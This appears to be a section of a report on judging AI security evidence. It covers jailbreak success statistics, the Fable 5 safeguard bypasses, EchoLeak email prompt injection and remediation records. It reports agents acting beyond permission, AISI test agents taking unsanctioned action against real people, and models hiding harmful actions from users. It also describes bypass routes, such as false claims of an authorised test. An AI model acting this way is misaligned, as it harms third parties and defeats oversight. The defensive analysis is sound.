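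A panel of judges reduces the problem but does not remove it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models from different companies review every apparent jailbreak of three Claude models, and counted it only if four agreed. Depending on the attack and the target, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of what the first scorer had flagged. The judges also disagreed with each other, with GPT-6 Astra Pro labeling 66.5% of the reviewed replies harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

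The same judge may make different mistakes on two products, so using it for both does not make the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems can have measured success rates of 60% and 46% even when both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. An assessor should ask for the judge's error rates on each product.

### Before and after a fix

Suppose an attack on the mail assistant succeeds 5% of the time, the vendor adds a filter, and the vendor believes the rate is now 1%. The usual formula for the number of independent trials needed on each side is

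n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real one. For 5% and 1%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.0016 ≈ 280

on each side, or 560 in total. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing model scores, includes this kind of calculation. Smaller improvements take many more trials.

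| Rate before the fix | Rate after the fix | Independent trials on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 5% | 1% | about 280 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Kaur finds that a test using AdvBench, a popular list of 520 harmful requests, has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement in the last row.

These are counts of independent trials. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.35 between attempts at the same scenario, the design effect is about 4.2, so matching 280 independent trials takes roughly 1,200 attempts spread over 120 scenarios. *evalci* can also resample whole groups of related attempts, so that ten attempts at one scenario don't count as ten independent trials.

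Anthropic's coding tests used 40 scenarios, so small differences between results can be due to chance. The number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 fell from 13 to 4 when probes were added. If the probes had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 3% of the time, so they probably helped. For Claude Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 60% of the time, so the rise is not evidence that the probes made Mythos 5 weaker.

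A vendor retesting one finding usually runs far fewer trials. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing twenty times in a row with no fix in place. It takes 59 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%.

Retesting only the attacks that succeeded can also make a system seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks that each work 2% of the time, and report the ones that succeed, about twenty. If the vendor changes something irrelevant and reruns those twenty, probably none will work. The success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to zero, although it was 2% all along. *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes a similar point about published jailbreaks, whose success rates can drop sharply when researchers require ten successes instead of one, because the stricter rule removes prompts that passed by luck. Testers can avoid this error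 by running each attack many times before the vendor changes the system.

### Errors that more trials cannot remove

All of these calculations treat the tested attacks as a fair sample of the attacks that matter. Kaur shows that without some link between tested and untested inputs, a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate elsewhere, because the failures may all lie in inputs the test left out. In her measurements, requests in AdvBench and another standard benchmark were about three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' queries. This doesn't show that the benchmark requests differ from real attacks, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

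The testers' instructions can also change the sample. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing an automated attacker's instructions changed both the attacks it wrote and the harms it uncovered. Two firms could attack the mail assistant with the same tool but different instructions, and get different success rates with equally narrow confidence intervals. An assessor should read the instructions as well as the results.

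A precise success rate for one model version may not hold for the next, and its margin of error doesn't cover that change. Franco ran 15,652 attempts against Claude Fable 5, and 2.72% succeeded, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point if the attempts were independent. On the same requests, 8.19% of attempts succeeded against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds, so part of the rise may be due to the attacker.

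When a test includes many near-copies of the same question, its success rate is less precise than the number of questions implies. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule, and models tended to get nearly all the variants of a rule right or nearly all wrong. Its questions therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, one-fortieth of their number, and accounting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

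Lists of attacks also often consist of rewordings. The vendor of the mail assistant reported four hundred failed attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.7%. If they were forty rewordings of each of ten templates, and rewordings of one template always failed together, the bound would be 26%. An assessor can calculate the second bound only if the vendor reports the number of templates, and neither bound applies to kinds of attack the testers never tried.

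## Failures found after release

Once a product is on sale, outsiders try attacks that its testers never thought of, on the real system instead of a copy. A failure they find proves that customers were using a product with that weakness, and an assessor can compare it with what the vendor's tests had led customers to expect. Such failures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other attacks didn't work or went unnoticed.

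### What Anthropic tested before releasing Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology. A probe screens the model's internal calculations in every conversation and passes anything that looks like hacking to a classifier, a second model that helps decide whether to block it. In most products, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

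Anthropic distinguishes between a task-specific jailbreak, which gets the model to complete one hacking task, and a universal jailbreak, which unblocks most or all hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported the claim, made at launch, that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

The 1,000 hours are Anthropic's estimate for a public bug bounty that had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. That averages 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones. The contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself, and found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that contestants could not automate their attacks through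 the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

Other testers had more success. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent five days adapting an older method to the final safeguards and then got the modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Fable 5's own safeguards and got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to finish. Anthropic published these results on the day of release, but a customer who read only the sentence about universal jailbreaks would have missed them.

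### The Amazon report and the government's response

On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the ban the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

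SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear at first whether AISI's jailbreak had prompted the order, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the cause was a finding by Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The test tasks before release were openly offensive, such as developing ransomware, so the testers may have had little reason to explore a request that looks like the routine maintenance programmers ask for every day.

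The two sides disagree about how much the technique unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration exploit. Amazon won't discuss the details, and most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

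The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Which claims failed

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is right, but Anthropic had made several claims about the restriction, and some held up better than others.

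| Claim at release | Evidence against it or for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak | Fox Business reports a much broader bypass than Anthropic describes, and nobody has published the technique | Not contradicted by any published evidence |
| The safeguards should hold up for several days against top experts | AISI got single answers within hours, but not complete long tasks after about two more days | Contradicted for single answers |
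| The classifiers block offensive hacking work, including work that defenders also do | Amazon's researchers got vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration past them | Contradicted |
| Fable 5 helps a hacker no more than Opus 4.8 does | Opus 4.8 produced the same results in Anthropic's tests | Not contradicted, on Anthropic's own evidence |

Outside testing also gave the first claim some support. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI published this on 29 July, four weeks after Anthropic restored the model with the new classifier, so the result may not apply to the version that Amazon attacked.

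The seriousness of the third failure depends on how one grades a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale from 0 to 4, on which the first step is to judge how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it that December would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure harm, and Anthropic had made the same argument in its own defence a few weeks earlier. But the assessor of a safeguard has to judge only whether it blocked what the vendor said it would block, and in Amazon's case it didn't.

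### An independent test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The original version of Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, published that June, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful if two of three judge models rated the reply harmful. The strongest attack, a search by a second model, succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play, succeeded less than 0.2% of the time against either model. Across all attacks, the judges confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5.

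These results don't contradict Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, because Franco wasn't looking for any. The hacking results are evidence that the safeguards work, since the strongest attack succeeded on 0.4% of hacking requests to Fable 5, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. But these requests were short, unlike the codebase in Amazon's report.

The child-safety results show how a perfect score can mislead. Before release, Anthropic had found that Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 100% of single harmful requests in this area, but Franco's strongest attack succeeded on 13.7% of the child-safety requests. The two tests used different requests, and Franco's attacker could also try again after a refusal. Anthropic had also run longer conversations in which a simulated user kept pushing. These gave a better warning, since Fable 5 behaved appropriately only 88% of the time.

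One of the three judges had confirmed at least 99% of what it reviewed, so a reply needed only one other vote to be confirmed. With the stricter panel of five that Franco used later, and no other change, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5.

The revised *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also found that Fable 5 often gave no reply at all. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the strongest attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. A blank reply still stops the attacker, but much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack could disappear if the vendor loosens its safeguards because customers complain about blocked requests. Testers should therefore report how strict the safeguards were.

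### EchoLeak

The security firm Aim discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot by email. The flaw is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, and GCVE's copy of that entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, links to Aim's disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the disclosure, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised its patch in May and Aim published its report on 11 June.

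Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or do anything else unusual. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to act. But from January to May, Microsoft knew about the critical flaw while customers kept using the assistant unaware of it.

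*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the email got past several of Copilot's defences against this kind of attack, including a classifier meant to catch planted instructions and a step that removes links from replies. A vendor that had tested only the classifier, with a stored list of hostile texts, could have got a good score and missed the flaw. Jailbreak tests cover a different attacker, and a vulnerability scan would not have found the flaw either, because the attack didn't depend on an outdated program.

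A penetration test with an adaptive attacker could have found this failure. The testers would have needed an outside email address, a complete working copy of Copilot with fake secrets in its files, and enough time to revise the email each time a defence stopped it. They would also have had to watch for data leaving the system, since the reply on the user's screen might look normal.

The programmer Willison (2025) noted that a dozen products had already shown similar flaws, so there was reason to look for one in the mail assistant. He expects the problem wherever a system can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. The mail assistant does all three, so an assessor should ask for a test of that combination even if each part has passed its own test.

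Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed sensitive customer data. EchoLeak is therefore a proven vulnerability with no known breach. Customers have to rely on Microsoft's records for this, because the attack was designed so that they would not notice it.

### Incidents in 2026

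The flaw that CodeWall found in Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, had been there for two years, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values in their database queries, which is the standard protection, but had inserted field names directly into the queries. Conventional scanners missed the flaw. McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them. The Decoder also quotes a security analyst who thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated.

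ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a failure at Meta that involved no attacker. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. Someone followed the advice and exposed large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. A prompt-injection score would not have predicted this failure, because nobody injected a prompt. A simple test of whether the agent could post without approval might have caught the first step.

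The third case happened during testing, like the Anthropic incidents described earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of its hacking evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, so the case provides little evidence about how released products behave. It provides more evidence about monitoring, because AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and investigated.

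### Why incident counts are too low

Cobalt asked 450 security professionals whether their organisation had experienced a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Of these, 20% said yes, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Sampling error on the 20% is about four percentage points either way, but the missing answers add far more uncertainty. If the organisations of everyone who was unsure or preferred not to answer had had an incident, the figure would be 57%. Some of those who said no may also have failed to notice an incident.

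Cobalt's press release doesn't define an incident, and the wording of the question can make a large difference to the results. ITPro cites a survey by SailPoint, another security vendor, in which 39% of respondents said that AI agents had accessed unauthorised systems. The mail assistant's customer can't work out from either survey how likely a breach is.

Attacks that work well are the least likely to be counted among failures found after release. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, models often hid their harmful actions from the user. If an attacker gets an email assistant to forward a message and not mention it in its summary to the user, the attack may never be discovered.

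Other intrusions come to light by luck. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes an intruder who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. He kept his files on a server he had hacked, whose owner knew a group of malware researchers. The files included logs of more than 1,000 sessions, in which Claude objected nine times and Codex once. He got past the objections by claiming to be running an authorised test. If he had used a different server, outsiders might never have learned how easily the objections could be bypassed.

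Organisations also don't have to report most failures of this kind. European law requires them to notify a regulator of personal-data breaches that put people at risk. Spain's data protection agency learned this way of a breach in which the intruder reportedly used an AI agent, as described in TechRadar's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*. But an injected instruction that makes a security assistant downgrade an alert may not involve personal data. CNAS argues that the US government lacks a standing process to collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and grade their severity.

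### What monitoring records add

Monitoring records can supply the evidence of operating effectiveness that a two-week test can't. For the mail assistant, they could also show how many messages the approval step stopped and how long staff took to respond to alerts.

Stored records also let a vendor check whether anyone has already used a newly reported attack. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, a policy that VKTR says applies to business customers too, so it can search the past month when someone reports a new jailbreak. Thirty days is short, though. If the maker of an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak had kept 30 days of traffic and first searched it when the patch was ready in May, it would have found nothing from before April.

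Help Net Security reports that Fable 5's safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure shows that the safeguards are running and roughly how often they interrupt people, but not how many attacks they miss, because a missed attack doesn't activate them.

A vendor can estimate how many attacks its monitor misses by planting harmless test attacks in live traffic without telling the people who watch the alerts. Suppose the vendor of the mail assistant plants 50 in a month and its monitor flags 40 of them, or 80%. If the monitor also flags 16 real attacks that month, the true number is probably nearer 20 (16 / 0.8). The estimate is too low if real attackers are better at hiding than the testers, which is likely for the attackers who matter most. Still, a report of "no incidents" is much stronger evidence when the vendor can also show that its monitor caught 40 of 50 planted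 attacks.

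## Remediation records: fixes, retests and accepted risks

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) analyzed more than 16,000 of Cobalt's penetration tests, and every one found at least one reportable issue. A customer should therefore expect a vendor's test report to contain findings, and can learn a lot from what the vendor did about them. The remediation record documents how the vendor handled each flaw, whether it was found through a penetration test, an outsider's email or the vendor's own monitoring.

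### One finding from report to closure

Outsiders can mislead the security-operations assistant by planting text in the logs it reads. Suppose one version can close tickets by itself, and testers get it to close a serious alert in 30 of 100 runs. The numbers and dates in this example are fictitious. A month later, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
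| Identifier | F-07, reported 2 March | Whether the testers' report uses the same number, and whether any numbers are missing from the sequence |
| Evidence | Text planted in a log field; alert closed in 30 of 100 runs; outputs and tool calls attached | Whether another tester could repeat the attack |
| Severity | High | Whether anyone changed the rating later, and why |
| Owner | Head of the ticketing product | Whether this person has the authority to change the system |
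| Decision | Fix by 16 March | Whether the vendor met its own deadline |
| Change made | Prompt edited 9 March; right to close tickets removed 23 March | Whether the live system's change history shows the same changes |
| Versions | Model, prompt and tool permissions at each test | Whether customers use the system that the testers retested |
| Retest result | Counts for the original text and for new attacks | Whether the retest could have exposed a failed repair |
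| Closure | Remaining risk accepted on 1 April by the head of security, until 1 October | Who made the decision, and when they must look at it again |

The evidence field should record the attack text, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. If it held only a screenshot of one closed ticket, ten failed attempts in a later retest would mean little, because the attack might have worked at most one time in fifty even before the fix.

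The choice of owner matters because a finding like this rarely belongs to one team. Allahbakhsh and colleagues trace the assistant's failure to how its retrieval, prompt, tool permissions, workflow and escalation rules fit together, and conclude that no single model patch will repair it. If the vendor assigns the finding to the engineer who writes the prompts, that engineer will probably respond by rewriting the prompt.

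This record also includes the repair that failed. The vendor edited the prompt, found that the edit was not enough, and removed a permission a week after its own deadline. A record of only the last change would leave out the missed deadline. It would also leave out why the permission has to stay off, which someone will want to know when customers ask to have it restored.

### Seven repairs and their retests

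A vendor can repair such a flaw in several places. What a retest has to show depends on which one it chose.

| Repair | What it changes | What a retest must show |
|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase | Text with known hostile wording no longer reaches the model | Rewordings, translations and other encodings fail too, and harmless text that contains the phrase still gets through |
| Reword the system prompt | The developer's instructions that accompany the untrusted text | New attacks fail over many runs, including attacks by someone who knows the new prompt |
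| Retrain the model | The model's response to text of every kind | Techniques that were absent from the training attacks fail, and the model still does its ordinary work |
| Add a filter | Which documents or actions get past a separate classifier | Attacks aimed at the filter and the model together fail, and users' tasks still get done when the filter reacts |
| Check outputs in code | Which of the model's outputs the program acts on | The check covers every route to the harmful action |
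| Remove a permission | What the application can do, whatever the model requests | A direct call with the assistant's credentials fails, and no other tool has the same effect |
| Require human approval | Who makes the final decision | Approvers reject harmful requests at a realistic workload |

Phrase blocking, prompt edits, retraining and filters make an attack less likely to work, so testers have to attack again and measure how often they succeed. Code checks and permissions limit what a successful attack can do, and testers can often check the cases one by one.

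Two cases in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) show how the right retest depends on the fix. In one, testers got an AI tutor to discuss topics unsuitable for its young students, and recommended stricter input checks, an output filter and a better system prompt. Only new attacks can show whether those fixes work. In the other, testers got a financial firm's fraud-detection model to reveal customers' personal data and parts of the database's structure. The fix included limiting the model to the data fields it needed, which a tester can verify by requesting the other fields with the model's credentials.

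Checks in code also fix a common flaw that has little to do with the model's judgement. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* describes developers who pass a model's replies to other programs without sanitizing them, which lets an attacker who controls a reply attack those programs. Developers have known for years how to sanitize such text, and the fix works whichever model wrote the reply.

Tests of human approval should cover the people as well as the software. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, approval is stronger when the approver has independent evidence, can see where the information came from, understands how uncertain it is, and has the time and authority to disagree.

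*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of repair on the small model Qwen3-4B, using AgentDojo's simulated tasks. PIPETTE is also the name of the researchers' own retraining method. The table gives averages over five kinds of stored attack.

| Repair | Example | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
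| None | | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | 17% | 49% | 61% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 3% | 34% | 64% |
| Separation in code | CaMeL | 2% | 37% | 58% |
| Retraining | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

The filter stopped most attacks, but under attack the agent finished fewer tasks with it than with no defence. Filters of this kind discard the whole document, including the data the user needed, when they detect something suspicious. CaMeL loses tasks because one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model with no access to tools reads the outside text, so the agent struggles when its next step depends on what a document contains. A vendor that retested only the attacks would miss both problems.

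Retraining performed best, though its designers ran the comparison and used stored attacks. Many vendors also can't retrain their models. He and colleagues worked with open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, but a vendor that rents its model usually has to wait for the supplier to retrain it.

### A prompt edit, then a removed permission

The vendor of the security-operations assistant started with the easiest fix, adding a paragraph to the system prompt that told the model to treat log entries as data. The table shows the fictitious results of each test.

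| Version of the assistant | Attack | Runs in which the text misled the assistant | Tickets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original text | 30 of 100 | 30 |
| Edited prompt | Original text | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Edited prompt | Adaptive attacker | 12 of 100 | 12 |
| Edited prompt, no right to close tickets | Adaptive attacker | 12 of 100 | 0 |

If the old success rate still held, 100 failed attacks in a row would almost never happen by chance, so the edit clearly works against the original attack text. Scarfone and colleagues recommend repeating the original test exactly, which would be enough for a missing software patch. Here the testers also ran an adaptive attack, and 12 of 100 attempts still got the alert closed.

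The 30% and 12% figures come from different attacks, so the report should not say that the edit cut the risk from one to the other. Before the edit, the adaptive attacker might have succeeded 60 times in 100, or only 12 times, in which case the edit did nothing to stop this attacker. The testers can find out only by running the adaptive attack on the old version too, so the vendor should keep a working copy of that version.

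The vendor then removed the assistant's right to close tickets. The adaptive attacker misled the assistant as often as before, but no tickets closed. For this repair, the 100 runs matter less than one direct test, in which a tester logs in with the assistant's credentials, calls the function that closes tickets and is refused. Ordinary code in the ticketing system enforces the restriction, so repeating the test later should give the same result.

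The testers still have to look for other ways to hide an alert. The assistant in Allahbakhsh and colleagues' example can also rank incidents and suppress duplicates. If it can mark a serious alert as a duplicate of a harmless one, or rank it last in a queue that nobody finishes, an attacker can hide the alert without the right to close tickets.

Whether the finding is fixed depends on the failure criteria the testers wrote before the first test. Under those criteria, misleading the analyst also counts as a failure, so the 12 runs are still failures. Their consequence is smaller because an analyst now makes the decision.

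The testers can measure how much protection the analysts add by mixing the 12 misleading summaries with ordinary alerts. Suppose that analysts who see only the summary close 8 of the 12, and analysts who also see the original alert close 1. Twelve cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result would give the vendor good reason to show analysts the original alert. The assessor could also estimate that, across the whole chain, about 1 attempt in 100 gets a serious alert closed when analysts see the original, compared with 8 in 100 when they rely on the summary.

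### Retraining on a larger haul of attacks

Developers who can retrain a model often train it on attacks that their own testing tools have found. He et al. tested whether training on more attacks makes a model stronger. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

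The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each of the two sets of data. They then attacked both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using one stored attack and two adaptive ones that had not been used in the training. They scored each copy on the attack that worked best against it. The copy trained on the larger set failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on the smaller set.

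Their explanation is that both attack tools earn a reward for each success, so once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it reuses the trick on task after task. Both also have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training a model on thousands of such attacks may therefore teach it to resist only a few tricks.

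To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. They then measured how well these techniques explained attacks from an unrelated source, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and the copy trained on them failed only 20.0% of the time, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

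The headline comparison is less certain than it looks because it covers only 40 tasks, so 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 failures. If the two copies were equally robust, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The copy trained on the larger set of attacks did worse in three of the four settings, but the other gaps were only one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. No one has checked the automated scoring of techniques against human judgement. The study gives good reason to doubt that training on a larger set of attacks makes a model safer, and weaker evidence that it makes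 a model less safe.

The training method made a larger difference than the choice of attacks to train on. Using PISmith's attacks, He and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack, instead of rewarding it for good outcomes. This version failed 12.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the version trained by reward on the same attacks. But it completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53.6% compared with 60.8%. For the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the copying method cut completed tasks from 40% to about 16%.

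A vendor that reports "retrained on 7,000 successful attacks" is describing only its effort. Help Net Security suggests asking instead how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still completed its tasks.

### Regression tests for GPT-6 Astra

A retest soon after a fix can't show whether a later change will undo the fix. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes regression testing to make sure all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered". OpenAI combined this with a new wave of attacks by its latest internal attackers, and runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate and respond to new findings.

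If an old jailbreak works again, a hole that OpenAI had closed has reopened. Even if all the old jailbreaks fail, only new attacks can show whether the model's resistance is general. OpenAI tested this in multi-turn conversations, using attackers it had kept out of training. The model passed at a given number of attempts only if every attempt failed.

An assessor should also ask which layer of protection makes an old jailbreak "covered". OpenAI's protection against hacking requests includes the model's own refusals, classifiers that watch the conversation, and later detection of abusive accounts. In OpenAI's test of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model alone still let some through. An old jailbreak could be covered because Astra refuses it or because a classifier blocks it. If only the classifier blocks it, the coverage disappears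 when someone switches off the classifier or uses the model through a service that lacks it.

*Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI has a regression process, but does not give the number of stored jailbreaks, how often OpenAI ran each one or how many failed at first. Without those figures, an outsider can't judge how well the process works.

If the vendor of the security-operations assistant keeps old attacks for regression tests, it has to store each one with its original settings, its old success rate and the criterion for success. If success for F-07 is defined as a closed ticket, the regression test will always pass once the vendor removes the assistant's permission to close tickets, even if the assistant becomes much easier to mislead. The vendor should therefore record both how often the attack text misleads the assistant and how often that leads to harm.

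### How many AI findings get fixed

Cobalt's figures on repairs are the most widely quoted. Cobalt (2025) reported that its customers had resolved 69% of serious findings from all its penetration tests, but only 21% of those in AI applications, the lowest share for any type of test. In Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the AI share rose to 38%. Cobalt gives 77.3% for programming interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data.

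These figures depend on what counts as resolved. An owner may have marked the finding as fixed, a tester may have confirmed the fix, or the company may have removed the feature. Prompt injection, the most frequent AI finding in Cobalt's 2026 data, may have no complete fix to confirm. If a company leaves the model unchanged but removes its dangerous tools, one record-keeper might close the finding and another might leave it open, so two companies with equally safe products could report very different rates.

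Companies that pay for Cobalt's tests are probably more concerned about security than most, so the fix rate elsewhere could be lower. But Cobalt began testing AI applications only in 2022, and many of the AI findings may be recent. Companies have had less time to fix recent flaws, which would lower the share of AI flaws fixed even if companies treated them like any others.

The 38% is not directly comparable with Cyentia Institute's finding that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. The typical organisation's fix rate can differ widely from the rate for a pool of findings. Suppose nine companies each fix 9 of their 10 findings, and a tenth fixes none of its 90. The typical company has fixed 90% of its findings, but only 81 of the 180 findings, or 45%, are fixed. The share for programming interfaces is a better comparison for the 38%.

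The median time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days between the two reports, although companies were fixing more of them. Cobalt argues that companies fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and have now started on harder ones, which need design changes, work with suppliers or retraining. This is possible because the measure leaves out findings that nobody fixed. Suppose a team fixes 21 of 100 findings, all of them easy. The median is the time taken by the 11th fastest repair. A year later, the team fixes 21 easy flaws exactly as fast as before and 17 hard ones much more slowly. The median now lies between the 19th and 20th fastest repairs, which are among the slowest of the easy ones, so it has risen even though easy flaws take no longer to fix.

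The same figures would also fit a team that had simply become slower. They may not measure the same thing, since Cobalt called the 19 days a mean in its 2025 report and a median in 2026. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* also describes the 2026 rate as two open flaws for every one fixed, but a 38.4% fix rate means about 1.6 open flaws for every one fixed.

Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics 2026 State of Pentesting Report* uses a better measure, the half-life, which is the time it takes to fix half of a set of findings. It reflects both speed and completeness, because unfixed findings lengthen it. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life ranges from 10 days in the best organisations to 249 days in the worst. If only 38% of a set of AI findings have been fixed, the set may not have reached its half-life.

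Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI applications was SQL injection, at 19.4%, which developers can fix themselves. Cobalt also blames a lack of expertise, tight budgets, and pressure to release products before the security team has time to test them.

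A vendor waiting for its supplier to fix a flaw can still limit the damage. Cobalt's technology chief recommends blocking the model's access to data instead of waiting. For a flaw in a rented model, the record should therefore contain the date the vendor told the supplier, the supplier's answer, and what the vendor restricted in the meantime. A record that contains only "waiting for supplier" shows that the flaw is still open and that nobody has reduced its effect.

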